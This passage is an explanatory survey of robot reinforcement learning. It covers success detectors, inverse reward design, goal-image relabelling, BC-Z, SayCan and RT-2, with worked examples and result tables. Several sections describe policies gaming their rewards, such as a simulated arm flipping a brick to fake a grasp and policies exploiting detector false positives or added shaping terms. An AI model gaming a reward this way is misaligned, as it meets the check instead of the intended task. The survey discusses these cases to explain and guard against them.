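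VICE treats any success that doesn't resemble its examples as a failure, so it needs many examples (10,000 for the cylinder task). *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) needed only 80 photographs per task because a person also labeled some of the robot's own images during training. At regular intervals, the system shows the person the image from the robot's recent experience that the detector rates highest, and the person labels it as a success or a failure. Choosing the images on which the detector was least certain worked less well. A policy can only exploit images that the detector wrongly accepts, and those are among the highest rated.

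They tested the idea on a real arm, with 25 questions for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth over a box and 75 for putting a book on a shelf. Training took between one and a half and four hours per task. The success rates over ten trials were:

| Task | Detector trained once | VICE | Questions | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
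| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Ten trials are too few to distinguish 60% from 80%, but the results in the first and last columns are clear. Questions give VICE examples of new kinds of success, and VICE uses the thousands of images nobody has time to label. For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward based on the distance between the gripper and its final position. The gripper moved straight to that position without draping the cloth over the box.

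*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later system for real robots that gets its reward from VICE. But none of this would reliably have prevented the faked grasp, because the person answering the questions sees the same camera image as the detector and would probably say yes if it seemed to show a grasp.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) accepts that the reward will contain mistakes and has the robot treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She doesn't think of lava. Her test maps have no lava, so a reward that forbids it would have led to the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. The robot therefore can't learn anything about lava from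 her choice, and a cautious robot should stay off it.

They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces, by her true standards, in the situations she has in mind. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Rewards here are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells crossed. The designer wrote the weights $\tilde w$, and $w$ is a candidate for the weights she intended, with prior probability $P(w)$. $\tilde M$ is the world she had in mind, and $\tilde\phi$ holds the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces there. The product $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ is the value of that behaviour if $w$ is what she wants. A large $\beta$ means she is good at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could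 have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just by assigning a high value to all behaviour.

Suppose two features describe the brick. The first is 1 if its underside is above 3 cm, and the second is 1 if its lowest point is above 3 cm. Otherwise, each is 0. The designer imagines only upright bricks, which the robot can lift, giving $(1,1)$, or leave alone, giving $(0,0)$. She can write one of three rewards, and what she wants is also one of these three, each equally likely beforehand. A, with weights $(1,0)$, rewards a high underside. B, with weights $(0,1)$, rewards a high lowest point. C, with weights $(-1,0)$, penalizes a high underside. In the world she imagines, A and B lead the robot to lift the brick, and C leads it to leave the brick alone.

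She writes A. With $\beta=5$, she would do this with probability $e^{5}/(2e^{5}+1)\approx0.498$ if she wants A or B, and $e^{-5}/(2e^{-5}+1)\approx0.007$ if she wants C. Normalizing gives A and B just under 50% each and C 0.7%. The robot then discovers that it can flip the brick, which gives $(1,0)$. Flipping is worth 1 under A and 0 under B, whereas lifting is worth 1 under both, so a robot that plans for the worse of these two candidates lifts the brick.

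If $\beta$ is only 1, C still has a probability of 20%. A robot that also guards against C won't touch the brick at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overcaution and note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as unexpected lava.

In grid-world simulations, the method reliably kept the robot off lava when the map marked each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings. It did much worse when a classifier sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target and the written reward applied to those labels. The labels are not a weighted sum of the sensor readings, so the method had to find a weighted sum that matched the behaviour as well as estimate the uncertainty. Robots that rely on learned perception face a similar problem.

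The method also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the designer's errors follow a simple pattern, and that the computer can work out the behaviour each reward would produce. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction to weighted sums but still requires a workable prior over possible rewards. For the flipped brick, the hardest requirement to meet is knowing $\tilde M$. Popov and colleagues' arm flipped the brick in the same simulator they had built to train it. Unless someone told the robot that the designers had been imagining upright bricks, the calculation would treat the flip as foreseen.

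### Rewards written by language models

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a later theoretical paper, also assumes that the true reward is unknown and too complex to write down exactly, and that the written reward approximates it. Practitioners now use reward models that judge many tasks alongside detectors trained for a single task.

Engineers now also use language models to write rewards as program code. Typically, the model receives a description of the task and the simulator and writes several candidate rewards. A computer trains a policy on each, and the model revises its code based on the results. This saves much of the trial and error that Popov and colleagues did by hand and makes shaping terms easy to add. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, warns that every added shaping term gives a policy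 something new to exploit. The survey isn't about robots, but the flipped brick is an example of this problem, which can arise whether a person or a language model writes the term.

Automatic revision can catch such a mistake only if the mistake shows up in the results it uses. Suppose the program ranks candidate rewards by how often the arm grasps the brick, and counts a grasp whenever the brick's underside is above 3 cm. A reward that teaches the arm to flip bricks could then rank first, and the language model would try to improve on it. Someone still has to choose the right point on the brick to measure, or watch the arm from an angle that shows whether it is holding anything.

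## Many tasks at once: success detectors in MT-Opt and goal pictures in Actionable Models

The Duplo reward took several attempts to get right and covered only one task, while a household robot would need to do hundreds. In April 2021, two overlapping teams at Google proposed different ways to specify many tasks without writing a reward for each. They used the same kind of robot arm and much of the same data. MT-Opt learned to recognize success at each task from labelled images. Actionable Models had no list of tasks and trained the robot to bring about whatever scene a picture showed. Both methods are now dated, but later systems have kept parts of each.

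### Twelve tasks and their detectors

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) extended QT-Opt from one task to twelve. Each of seven arms worked over two bins, one holding plastic food and the other a divided plate. In eight tasks, the robot had to lift either any object or a specific one (a banana, bottle, sausage, milk carton, box, can or carrot). In the other four, it had to put down what it had just lifted, either anywhere on the plate or in one of three sections. The policy received the camera image and the number of the task. The numbers were arbitrary, so the policy could learn which task each one referred to only from the rewards.

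QT-Opt's drop test can't distinguish a sausage from a carrot, so MT-Opt used a single success detector that uses the final images of an attempt to estimate how likely the robot is to have done each task. This only works for tasks whose success is visible at the end.

To start a new task, a person spent about half an hour filming pairs of short videos of outcomes. In one video, for example, there was always something on the plate, and in the other the plate was always empty. Between pairs, the person changed the lighting, background and objects so that the detector couldn't associate success with a particular tablecloth or the person's hand. The failures included near misses, such as food lying beside the plate. People could also label stored attempts, such as by picking out those in which a robot had lifted a carrot for the "any object" task.

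When the robots practised a task, they produced scenes that the detector misjudged. People labelled these scenes too and retrained the detector, which also helps guard against policies that exploit its mistakes. They eventually labelled about 5,000 images per task. Some labels followed from others, since a lifted carrot is always a success for "lift any object" and a failure for "lift the banana".

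The detector received images from three cameras, although the policy used only one. People often couldn't tell from a single view whether the robot had succeeded, and this ambiguity had made the faked grasp possible.

### One attempt as data for several tasks

Suppose a robot told to lift the sausage lifts the carrot. A system that learns each task separately would record only a failure to lift the sausage. MT-Opt runs the success detectors for all the lifting tasks on the final images and stores a copy of the attempt for each task. The attempt counts as a success at lifting the carrot, a success at lifting any object, and a failure at the other six tasks. Q-learning allows this because the effect of the arm's movements on the objects doesn't depend on the assigned task. Kalashnikov and colleagues call the procedure task impersonation.

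Sharing every attempt with every task gave an average success rate of 21% over the twelve tasks, compared with 32% for a single network without any sharing. An attempt to put food on a plate counts as a failure to lift a can, but it provides little information about how to lift one, and thousands of such failures drown out the near misses. The final version therefore shared attempts only within the group of lifting tasks or within the group of placing tasks. It also balanced the training data so that each task had equal weight and the proportion of successes within a task stayed constant.

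Kalashnikov and colleagues tested each policy 100 times per task. For the lifting tasks, the table compares MT-Opt with QT-Opt policies that learned one task each from the attempts collected for it:

| Object to lift | Attempts collected for the task | Trained alone | MT-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 635,000 | 88% | 89% |
| Carrot | 80,000 | 71% | 70% |
| Bottle | 11,000 | 2% | 69% |
| Banana | 9,000 | 4% | 33% |
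| Milk carton | 6,000 | 1% | 51% |
| Can | 6,000 | 1% | 43% |
| Box | 6,000 | 0% | 29% |
| Sausage | 5,000 | 2% | 38% |

MT-Opt succeeded 53 to 87% of the time on the placing tasks. These tasks have no single-task comparison because a policy trained only to place an object would have started with an empty gripper.

Learning the tasks together therefore helped a great deal when a task had little data, but made no difference when it had plenty. Most of the gain came from training one network on all the tasks and giving the rare ones enough weight, rather than from sharing attempts between tasks. A single network that learned all twelve tasks from balanced data, with no sharing, averaged 55%. Adding sharing raised the average to 58%, a difference small enough to be chance, and raised the average for the six rarest tasks from 42% to 50%.

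### How easy tasks supplied data for hard ones

The robots began collecting data with two crude scripts. The lifting script resembled QT-Opt's and succeeded in about 10% of attempts. The placing script released an object at a random position above the plate bin and succeeded in 47% of attempts. These successes were enough to train the first policies for lifting and placing any object, which then replaced the scripts for data collection.

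A robot trying to lift any object will sometimes lift a sausage, and the success detector for sausage lifting identifies those attempts. The robots made 5,400 attempts specifically at lifting a sausage, of which 800 succeeded. Another 11,200 successful sausage lifts came from attempts to lift any object. After each attempt to lift, a robot tried one of the placing tasks, and a motor then tipped the bins to shuffle the food and return it. *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Hausman and Chebotar, 2021) reports a total of 9,600 robot hours, or 57 days of continuous work by seven arms. The robots made nearly 800,000 attempts over 16 months.

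To test whether the extra successes alone explained the improvement, Kalashnikov and colleagues also trained a separate sausage policy on all 12,000 successes but only the 4,600 failures from attempts at that task. It succeeded 3% of the time, whereas MT-Opt, with the same successes, reached 39%. They attribute much of the gain to the hundreds of thousands of failures from other tasks, many of which show the robot lifting the wrong object and so provide examples of what doesn't count as a sausage. This is plausible, but the balanced network that shared no attempts scored 38% on sausages without those failures, so learning to tell carrots from cans in the same network may have been enough.

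To add two new tasks, picking up a cloth and covering an object with it, the team trained new detectors, collected data with the existing policies and continued training the system. After less than a day of collection, the robots picked up the cloth in 70% of attempts and covered the object in 44%, compared with 33% and 5% for a policy that learned only these two tasks. With more data, the success rates rose to 92% and 79%. Hausman and Chebotar call these higher rates "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task, but the robots had practised both tasks thousands of times by then.

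### When the detector is wrong

When the detector in MT-Opt wrongly reports success, the failed attempt is rewarded and also filed under the wrong task. Kalashnikov and colleagues measured how often this happens using images from a robot whose data they had excluded from the detector's training. On attempts at the task itself, the detector wrongly reported success in at most 2% of cases. On the outcomes of other tasks, the rate was 9% for the milk carton, 8% for the top left section of the plate and 5% for the top right.

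Even a 9% false-positive rate is high for a rare task. Suppose the robots lift 1,000 objects, 50 of them milk cartons. The detector missed 7% of real milk successes, so it would accept about 46 of the 50. If it also accepts 9% of the other 950 lifts, that adds about 86 false successes, and nearly two thirds of the lifts labeled as milk cartons in the training data would be of other objects. A policy trained on this data would be rewarded for lifting the wrong object.

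The effect of detector errors on the finished policies is hard to isolate. If false positives spoil shared data, sharing should have hurt the tasks with the worst detectors. Placing food in the top left section fits this prediction, with success falling from 75% without sharing to 53% with it. But success at lifting the milk carton rose from 42% to 51% despite the highest detector error rate, and success at placing food in the top right section hardly changed. Kalashnikov and colleagues warn that wrong assignments lead to poor performance, and their reasoning is sound, but they didn't measure the effect by training policies with better and worse detectors.

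### Hindsight relabelling

Task impersonation can reinterpret an attempt only as one of twelve tasks. Hindsight relabelling removes this limit by treating whatever the robot achieved as the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The player can learn from the miss because the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

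"Hindsight Experience Replay" aimed to avoid complicated shaping rewards, such as the brick-stacking reward of Popov and colleagues. In its simulations, an arm had to push a box to a given point, hit a puck so that it slid to a point out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The policy received the target position as an input, and the reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. A reward that rose as the object neared its target failed on every task, and in some experiments it taught the arm not to touch the box at all, because clumsy pushes lowered the reward. The lifting policy then worked on a real robot in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise in the observed positions.

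In those experiments, a goal was only the position of one object. The arm's final position and everything else on the table didn't matter. In *Actionable Models*, Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) used whole camera images as goals. Their policy receives the current image and a picture of the desired scene, so anyone with a camera can state a new task without first defining it to the system.

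### The cup and the spoon

If a robot's goal is a picture of a cup on a tray, it gets no reward for putting a spoon on the tray instead, because the cup is still where it was.

The computer relabels the attempt by storing it again as if the final camera image, with the spoon on the tray, had been the goal. The last action now earns a reward of 1. The computer also stores the part of the attempt that ends just after the lift, with that part's last image, the spoon in the air, as the goal. Value spreads backwards from each reward, as in QT-Opt, except that the network learns a separate value $Q(s,a,g)$ for each goal $g$.

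With $\gamma=0.9$ again but no penalty per step, and assuming that each next action in the attempt is the best one known, the three actions get these values:

| Action | Goal: cup on tray | Goal: spoon on tray | Goal: spoon in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close fingers on spoon | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Lift | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Put on tray and let go | 0 | 1 | not used |

Relabelling changes only the goal assigned to an attempt, so the record of what happened stays accurate. The robot learns nothing false about cups, and if someone later shows it a picture of the spoon on the tray, it has an example of how to produce that result.

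Andrychowicz and colleagues also kept each attempt with its original goal, as in the first column, so the robot learned that grabbing the spoon doesn't achieve the goal of getting the cup. Chebotar and colleagues couldn't do this because they reused more than 800,000 attempts from the MT-Opt project, whose robots had been given numbered tasks instead of goal pictures.

### Why successes alone do not suffice

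After relabelling, every stored action is an example of how to reach some goal. A network can fit these examples by giving high values to all actions, including ones the robots never tried. It would then give closing the fingers on empty air as high a value as closing them on the spoon. As in QT-Opt, an overestimate also raises the targets for earlier steps.

A robot that keeps practising corrects such errors itself, because it tries the overvalued action, misses its goal, and stores the failure. Actionable Models learned only from stored attempts, so Chebotar and colleagues had to supply failures artificially. For a stored state and goal, the computer samples an action that the robot did not take there and gives it a target of 0. The probability of choosing an action $\tilde a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,\tilde a,g)}$, which favours actions the network currently values highly. An action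 valued at 0.9 is about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one valued at 0.1. The computer skips actions nearly the same as the one the robot took.

Some of these artificial failures are actions that would have worked. There may be several good ways to grip the spoon, but the method assumes that a grip not used in one stored attempt would fail unless it worked in another. The robot therefore tends to stick to actions that appear in the data.

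A simpler way to create examples of failure is to pair an attempt with a random picture from the data and give it a reward of 0. In simulation, this was enough only for the easiest of four tasks, moving a block. A random picture often shows a very different scene, so recognizing the mismatch teaches the network little about which way to move the hand.

The data also had few attempts in which an object went all the way from the table to a plate, because MT-Opt's robots had lifted and placed objects in separate attempts. Chebotar and colleagues filled this gap with goal chaining. Suppose one attempt ends with a spoon in the air, and another starts there and ends with the spoon on a tray. The computer relabels the first attempt with the picture from the end of the second. The first attempt doesn't show whether the spoon can get from the air to the tray, so the computer uses the network's current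 estimate of how likely that is as the final reward. Once the network has learned from the second attempt, that estimate is high, and further training raises the estimates for the earlier steps of the first attempt.

### What the robots could do with a picture

Chebotar and colleagues tested one policy on three kinds of task, with 50 trials each. The robot had to pick up the object that the goal picture showed in its hand, from among up to eight; move one or two objects to within 5 cm of where the picture showed them; or put an object into a container such as a plate. The container task was the hardest, with 66% success, which fell to 8% without goal chaining. With relabelling but no artificial failures, the robot achieved 0% on all three tasks. The full method also handled some objects that were not in the data, including silverware, a towel and a rubber cord.

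In the simulated comparison, Actionable Models did better than behaviour cloning with goal pictures on all four tasks, but a policy trained on a single task with its own reward often did better on that task. The learned network was also a useful starting point for further training. With fewer than 10,000 attempts and an ordinary reward, robots that started from it grasped a box, a banana and a milk carton 27%, 20% and 20% of the time, compared with 0%, 4% and 1% for robots trained from scratch.

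These figures come from favourable conditions. To make a goal picture, the experimenters arranged the objects as they wanted them, photographed the scene with the robot's own camera, and then moved the objects to random starting positions. The picture therefore showed the same table, lighting and objects as the test. The experimenters also left the arm in view, because it appears in nearly every relabelled picture.

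### Too much detail and too little meaning

As with the photograph of the cabinet and the mug, the robot has to learn from data which details of a goal picture matter. Relabelling helps little, because the goal picture is always a frame from the attempt, so the light, the background and the arm's pose all match perfectly. The robot could therefore learn the proxy goal "move the arm to where the picture shows it", which fits every relabelled success. The robots in *Actionable Models* must have learned more than that, since they succeeded at tasks that required the objects to be in the right place. But Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* that even when the task is to push one object, the picture also specifies the position of every other object and of the robot.

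In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) measured how much the excess detail hurts performance. They trained versions of one policy on about 80,000 demonstrations, with the task given as a sentence, a photograph or a line drawing. In one test, the robot had to move one object near another after the experimenters had added five to nine objects that were not in the goal. Matching the photograph exactly would have meant removing them. With the photograph, the policy repeatedly grasped and put down an object, often the wrong one, in 67% of runs. With a drawing of only the relevant objects, this happened in 13%. There were only 15 runs of each kind, but the difference is large. Even without added objects, the photograph led to excessive retrying in 7 to 40% of runs, depending on the skill.

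A policy can also overlook part of the task that a goal picture shows. When the goal was a can standing upright, the policies given photographs or drawings tended to move the can to the right place but leave it on its side. The policy given the sentence "place can upright" stood the can up but positioned it less accurately.

A picture can't express some other requests at all. A photograph of a wiped table with a vase on it doesn't show that the robot should wipe the table before putting the vase down, or that it should put the vase down gently. A photograph also can't express "bring me any cup", because it always shows a particular cup. Nair and colleagues give the example of grasping any marker from a desk with several, and also mention tasks with no final state, such as moving to the right indefinitely. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for testing robots that tidy rooms, points out that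 a picture leaves open where objects outside the view should go, and may not show that one object belongs inside another. If the spoon should be in the drawer, the photograph shows a closed drawer. *Rearrangement* suggests a sequence of pictures as one extension, and some recent robot systems, including π0.7, use a model to generate pictures of intermediate goals.

MT-Opt's detectors handle a goal like "any cup" easily, because people can label images of many different cups as successes. But the detectors, like goal pictures, cover only the end of an attempt, so they can't check the order of the robot's steps or how it performed them.

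### Labels for every task or a picture for every request

With MT-Opt, the work comes before the first request. Twelve tasks at about 5,000 images each require about 60,000 labelled images, and a thirteenth task needs its own labels and more practice. Once the robot is trained, asking it for a sausage takes no further work. Actionable Models needs no labels, but every request needs a goal picture that fits the current scene. If labelling an image takes two seconds and arranging and photographing a scene takes a minute, labelling the images for one task takes as long as making about 170 goal pictures. For a task that the robot will repeat every day, the detector soon requires less work overall.

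Goal pictures are also awkward to obtain, because someone who wants to photograph the cup on the tray must first put it there, which completes the task. Pictures make more sense when the desired scene has already existed. A home robot could keep an image of the clean kitchen and use it as the goal after a messy dinner, much as *Rearrangement* describes. Chebotar and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can't use a picture from another scene or respond to a request for a type of object.

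Nair and colleagues combined elements of both approaches. They paid people online to describe robots' stored attempts, then trained a classifier to judge from an attempt's first and last images whether the robot had done what a sentence described. This classifier, too, needed added examples of failure, which they made by pairing attempts with sentences from other attempts and by swapping the first and last images. In simulation, the method outperformed goal pictures by about 30%, and one classifier could judge many tasks without a number to identify each.

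In much of this work, detectors that accept sentences have since replaced those with a fixed list of tasks. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) built them on Flamingo, a model pretrained on images and text, so that they would also work with wordings and scenes that were not in the robot data. False positives remain a problem. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies partly on attempts that a vision-language model has classified as successful, reports that the model answers "yes" too often when asked directly. It therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which removes many false successes but also rejects more real ones.

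Extra training on robot failures doesn't necessarily help either. *FailBench* (2026) tested such judges on 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources. Every detector specially trained to find robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Five of these detectors could be compared directly with the models they were built from, and all five did worse.

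## Tasks given as sentences: BC-Z, SayCan and RT-2

The policy in MT-Opt received its task as a number, which can only refer to a task the robot has already practised. The policy in Actionable Models received a picture, and someone has to arrange a scene before photographing it. A sentence avoids both problems if training connects its words with movements. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Google published three systems that took their tasks as sentences. The last, RT-2, introduced the term "vision-language-action model". Newer models now outperform all three, but current robots still use much of their design.

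### From words to movements in BC-Z

In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) trained one policy on 100 tasks, such as "place grapes in purple bowl" and "knock the bottle over". Each robot had one arm and a camera on its head, and worked at a table with 6 to 15 household objects.

A language network already trained on text converts the instruction into a list of 512 numbers, $z$. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so the list for an instruction the robot has never received can still be close to the lists for familiar ones. Jang and colleagues kept this network fixed and trained only the part that turns images and $z$ into movements.

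The camera image passes through a vision network, which computes a stack of feature maps, called channels. Each channel shows where in the image some pattern occurs. The instruction enters by rescaling and shifting these channels, a technique called FiLM:

$$x'_c=\gamma_c(z)\,x_c+\beta_c(z)$$

Here $x_c$ is channel $c$, and the scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ are weighted sums of the numbers in $z$, with weights learned in training. If a channel responds to purple curved edges, a large $\gamma_c$ can amplify it when the instruction mentions the purple bowl, and a $\gamma_c$ near zero can suppress it when the instruction is to pick up a towel. Training could also produce scales and shifts that hardly vary with $z$, and the robot would then behave the same way whatever the instruction.

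The network uses the adjusted features to predict how to move and turn the hand and how far to open the gripper. It does this ten times a second, and an attempt takes well over a hundred predictions.

### Copying people, then correcting the robot

Operators first recorded 11,108 demonstrations by steering the arm with handheld virtual-reality controllers. Training penalized the difference between the policy's predicted movement and the operator's actual movement. For position and rotation, the penalty was in practice the squared difference.

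The policy then attempted the tasks itself while an operator stood behind the robot. If the arm was about to do something unsafe or seemed likely to fail, the operator held down a switch, steered the arm back on course and released the switch. Jang and colleagues added recordings of these attempts to the data and retrained the policy. They repeated this process 16 times, which gave them another 14,769 recordings.

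The corrections show how to recover from the policy's own mistakes. To measure how much the corrections help, Jang and colleagues trained two policies on the same number of recordings. On eight tasks, the policy trained only on full demonstrations succeeded 23% of the time, and the one trained on data that was half corrections succeeded 47%.

### What "held-out" meant

Jang and colleagues then tested the robot on 29 held-out tasks (their results table lists 28), for which it had no demonstrations. These tasks mostly combined familiar words and objects in new ways. The training objects were split into two sets that never appeared on a table together, and most held-out tasks paired an object from one set with an object or action from the other. For example, the robot had placed grapes in a purple bowl and a bottle in a ceramic bowl, and now had to place grapes in a ceramic bowl.

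With four or five irrelevant objects on the table, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts on average. It put the grapes in the ceramic bowl 70% of the time and an apple there 20% of the time, but it never put a metal cup in the red bowl. The paper's better-known figure, 44% on 24 tasks, leaves out the tasks at which the robot always failed. (With that many irrelevant objects, the paper's results table shows only 20 tasks with any success, and those average about 44%.) The 32% average is the fairer summary because it doesn't exclude tasks based on their results.

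Even so, the tasks were difficult. For four of them, Jang and colleagues also trained separate policies on more than 300 demonstrations of the task, with corrections, and all of them failed completely. The shared policy succeeded at these tasks 82%, 75%, 33% and 0% of the time without training on any demonstrations of them.

Most failures came in the last centimetre, when the gripper didn't close, didn't let go, or narrowly missed the target. The arm usually moved towards the right objects, so the policy had mostly identified the right task but lacked the skill to finish it. On tasks it had trained on, the policy did about as well when given a sentence (40% success) as when given an arbitrary number for each task (42%). Unlike the numbers, sentences could also specify new tasks.

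### Keeping the scene from giving the task away

Two details in the appendix of *BC-Z* explain why the policy used the instruction at all. The first is how the tasks to demonstrate were chosen. When operators chose for themselves, they tended to pick whatever was easy given the objects in front of them. If the sponge lay next to the tray, they put it in the tray. The arrangement of the objects then predicted the task, so a policy could learn to rely on it and ignore the instruction. Jang and colleagues therefore had a computer choose each task at random.

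The second detail is that BC-Z added random noise to $z$ during training. The paper calls this critical to getting the policy to act on the instruction rather than on spurious correlations in the camera image. It doesn't explain why the noise helped, when one might expect it to make the instruction less useful. Perhaps the noise kept the network from memorizing 100 exact lists of numbers.

BC-Z reports the same problem when a video of a person doing the task replaces the sentence. The first video encoder sorted the videos into two clusters, one for each set of objects. It had apparently learned to recognize which objects were on the table, which is easier than recognizing what the person did with them. Training the encoder to predict the matching sentence's embedding helped, but the robot still succeeded at only 4% of held-out tasks when given them as videos.

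### SayCan: what is useful and what is possible

BC-Z's instructions were a verb and one or two nouns, but people also say things like "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?" A language model can suggest what to do, but it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, which has a language model choose from a fixed list of the robot's skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge".

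SayCan scores every skill by multiplying two probabilities and carries out the one with the highest product:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=p(\ell_\pi\mid i)\times p(c_\pi\mid s,\ell_\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a skill, $\ell_\pi$ its description, $i$ the person's request and $s$ the current situation. The first factor is the probability the language model assigns to the description as the next step of a plan for the request. SayCan gives the model a script in which people ask for things and a robot answers with numbered steps, then reads off the probability of each description as the next line, so the model can't propose anything that isn't on the list. The second factor is the probability that the skill will succeed if the robot starts it now, where $c_\pi$ stands for successful completion. Multiplying the two assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress.

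For picking up objects, the second factor comes from a value function like those in QT-Opt and MT-Opt. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the expected reward is the probability of success. In practice, the learned values ran from about 0.2 when a pick was impossible to 0.5 when it was certain, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. For example, a raw value of 0.23 becomes $(0.23-0.2)/(0.5-0.2)=0.1$.

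Suppose the robot is in the middle of the kitchen with the empty coke can in view but no sponge. For the request about the spill, with invented numbers, three of its skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Useful for the request | Likely to succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Pick up the coke can | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

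The language model alone would have the robot close its gripper on a sponge that isn't there, but the product selects "find a sponge". After the robot has driven to the sponge, the computer adds that step to the script and scores the skills again. "Pick up the sponge" might now get 0.8 for usefulness and 0.8 for success, for a product of 0.64. SayCan rules out "find a sponge" because the robot has just completed it. This repeats until "done" has the highest score.

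SayCan's skills combined earlier methods. A policy similar to BC-Z's controlled the arm to pick up objects, because cloned policies succeeded more often at the time than those trained with reinforcement learning. The value function was trained by reinforcement learning with MT-Opt, mostly in simulation. Simple hand-written programs handled driving and putting objects down.

### Right plans and finished tasks

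Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests, using PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. A majority vote of three people decided whether each plan would fulfil the request and whether the robot had then fulfilled it. In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of requests and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

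Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected the quality of the plans, but the robot carried out only about three quarters of its correct plans there, compared with almost nine tenths in the mock kitchen. Because the plans are in plain words, a person can also see how the system has interpreted a request before the arm moves.

Without the second factor, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. When Ahn and colleagues gave each of the 101 requests whole to the cloned policy, it completed none, not even simple ones such as "let go of the coke can". The policy had learned to respond to a fixed style of command, and these requests were phrased differently.

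About two thirds of SayCan's errors came from the language model and the rest from wrong estimates of what the robot could do. The model often ended long plans too early, for example after fetching one of two objects. It also had trouble with "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", though it did better when it had to explain the request first. The examples in its prompt could also bias it. If all of them were about apples, its scores for apples were wrong.

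### RT-2: actions written as text

In SayCan, the language model supplied general knowledge, such as what a sponge is for, but received no images of the kitchen. A separate policy received the images but could follow only its short commands. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) combined the general knowledge and the robot control in one network. It started from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, and trained them to output robot actions as text too.

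A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. RT-2 expresses each action as eight whole numbers, each a single token. The first number determines whether the robot ends the attempt. The next three specify how the hand should move, the three after that how it should turn, and the last how far to open the gripper. Each number except the first stands for one of 256 equal steps between the smallest and largest possible values.

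One action in the RT-2 paper is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The second number, 128, is in the middle of the range, so the hand hardly moves along the first axis. If the range were 10 cm in each direction, changing a number by one would move the hand about 0.8 mm, and 136 would move it about 6 mm along the third axis. The computer converts the numbers back into a motor command, takes a new image and runs the model again to get the next action. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, was too big to run on the robot, so it ran on remote computers and produced one to three actions per second.

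For training, Brohan and colleagues turned each demonstration into question-and-answer pairs. The question consists of the camera image and a sentence asking what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction, and the answer is the eight numbers. The network learns to make each number probable, given the ones before it:

$$\log p_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)=\sum_{k=1}^{8}\log p_\theta(a_k\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1},o,\ell)$$

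where $o$ is the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a_k$ the $k$-th number of action $a$. This is the behaviour cloning objective, and it is also how language models learn to continue a text. The same network could therefore go on practising with captions and questions about pictures from the web while it learned to control the robot. Between a half and two thirds of the training mixture was robot data, which came from demonstrations in an office kitchen with 13 robots over 17 months. The rest was web data.

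### Unseen objects and concepts

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller policy that had learned from the same demonstrations but not from the web. The table gives success rates for the largest version of RT-2:

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from training | 92% | 91% |
| Unseen objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% |
| Symbols ("move coke can near 3") | 16% | 82% |
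| Reasoning ("move apple to cup with same color") | 16% | 46% |
| Recognizing people in pictures | 20% | 53% |

The web data made no difference on familiar tasks, but it helped a great deal when the instruction or the scene was new. No robot demonstration had involved the digit 3, so RT-2 must have recognized it from its earlier training on images and text. The symbol test also shows that RT-2 could follow an instruction when it had to, because seeing a can and several symbols on a table wasn't enough to tell which symbol the person meant.

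Most of RT-2's improvement came from starting with a pretrained vision-language model. On unseen objects, backgrounds and rooms, a version with 5 billion parameters averaged 9% success when trained from scratch, 42% when pretrained and then fine-tuned on robot data alone, and 44% when web data stayed in the fine-tuning mixture. For the largest version, keeping the web data raised the average from 52% to 63%. Brohan and colleagues think the web data keeps the network from forgetting what it learned in pretraining.

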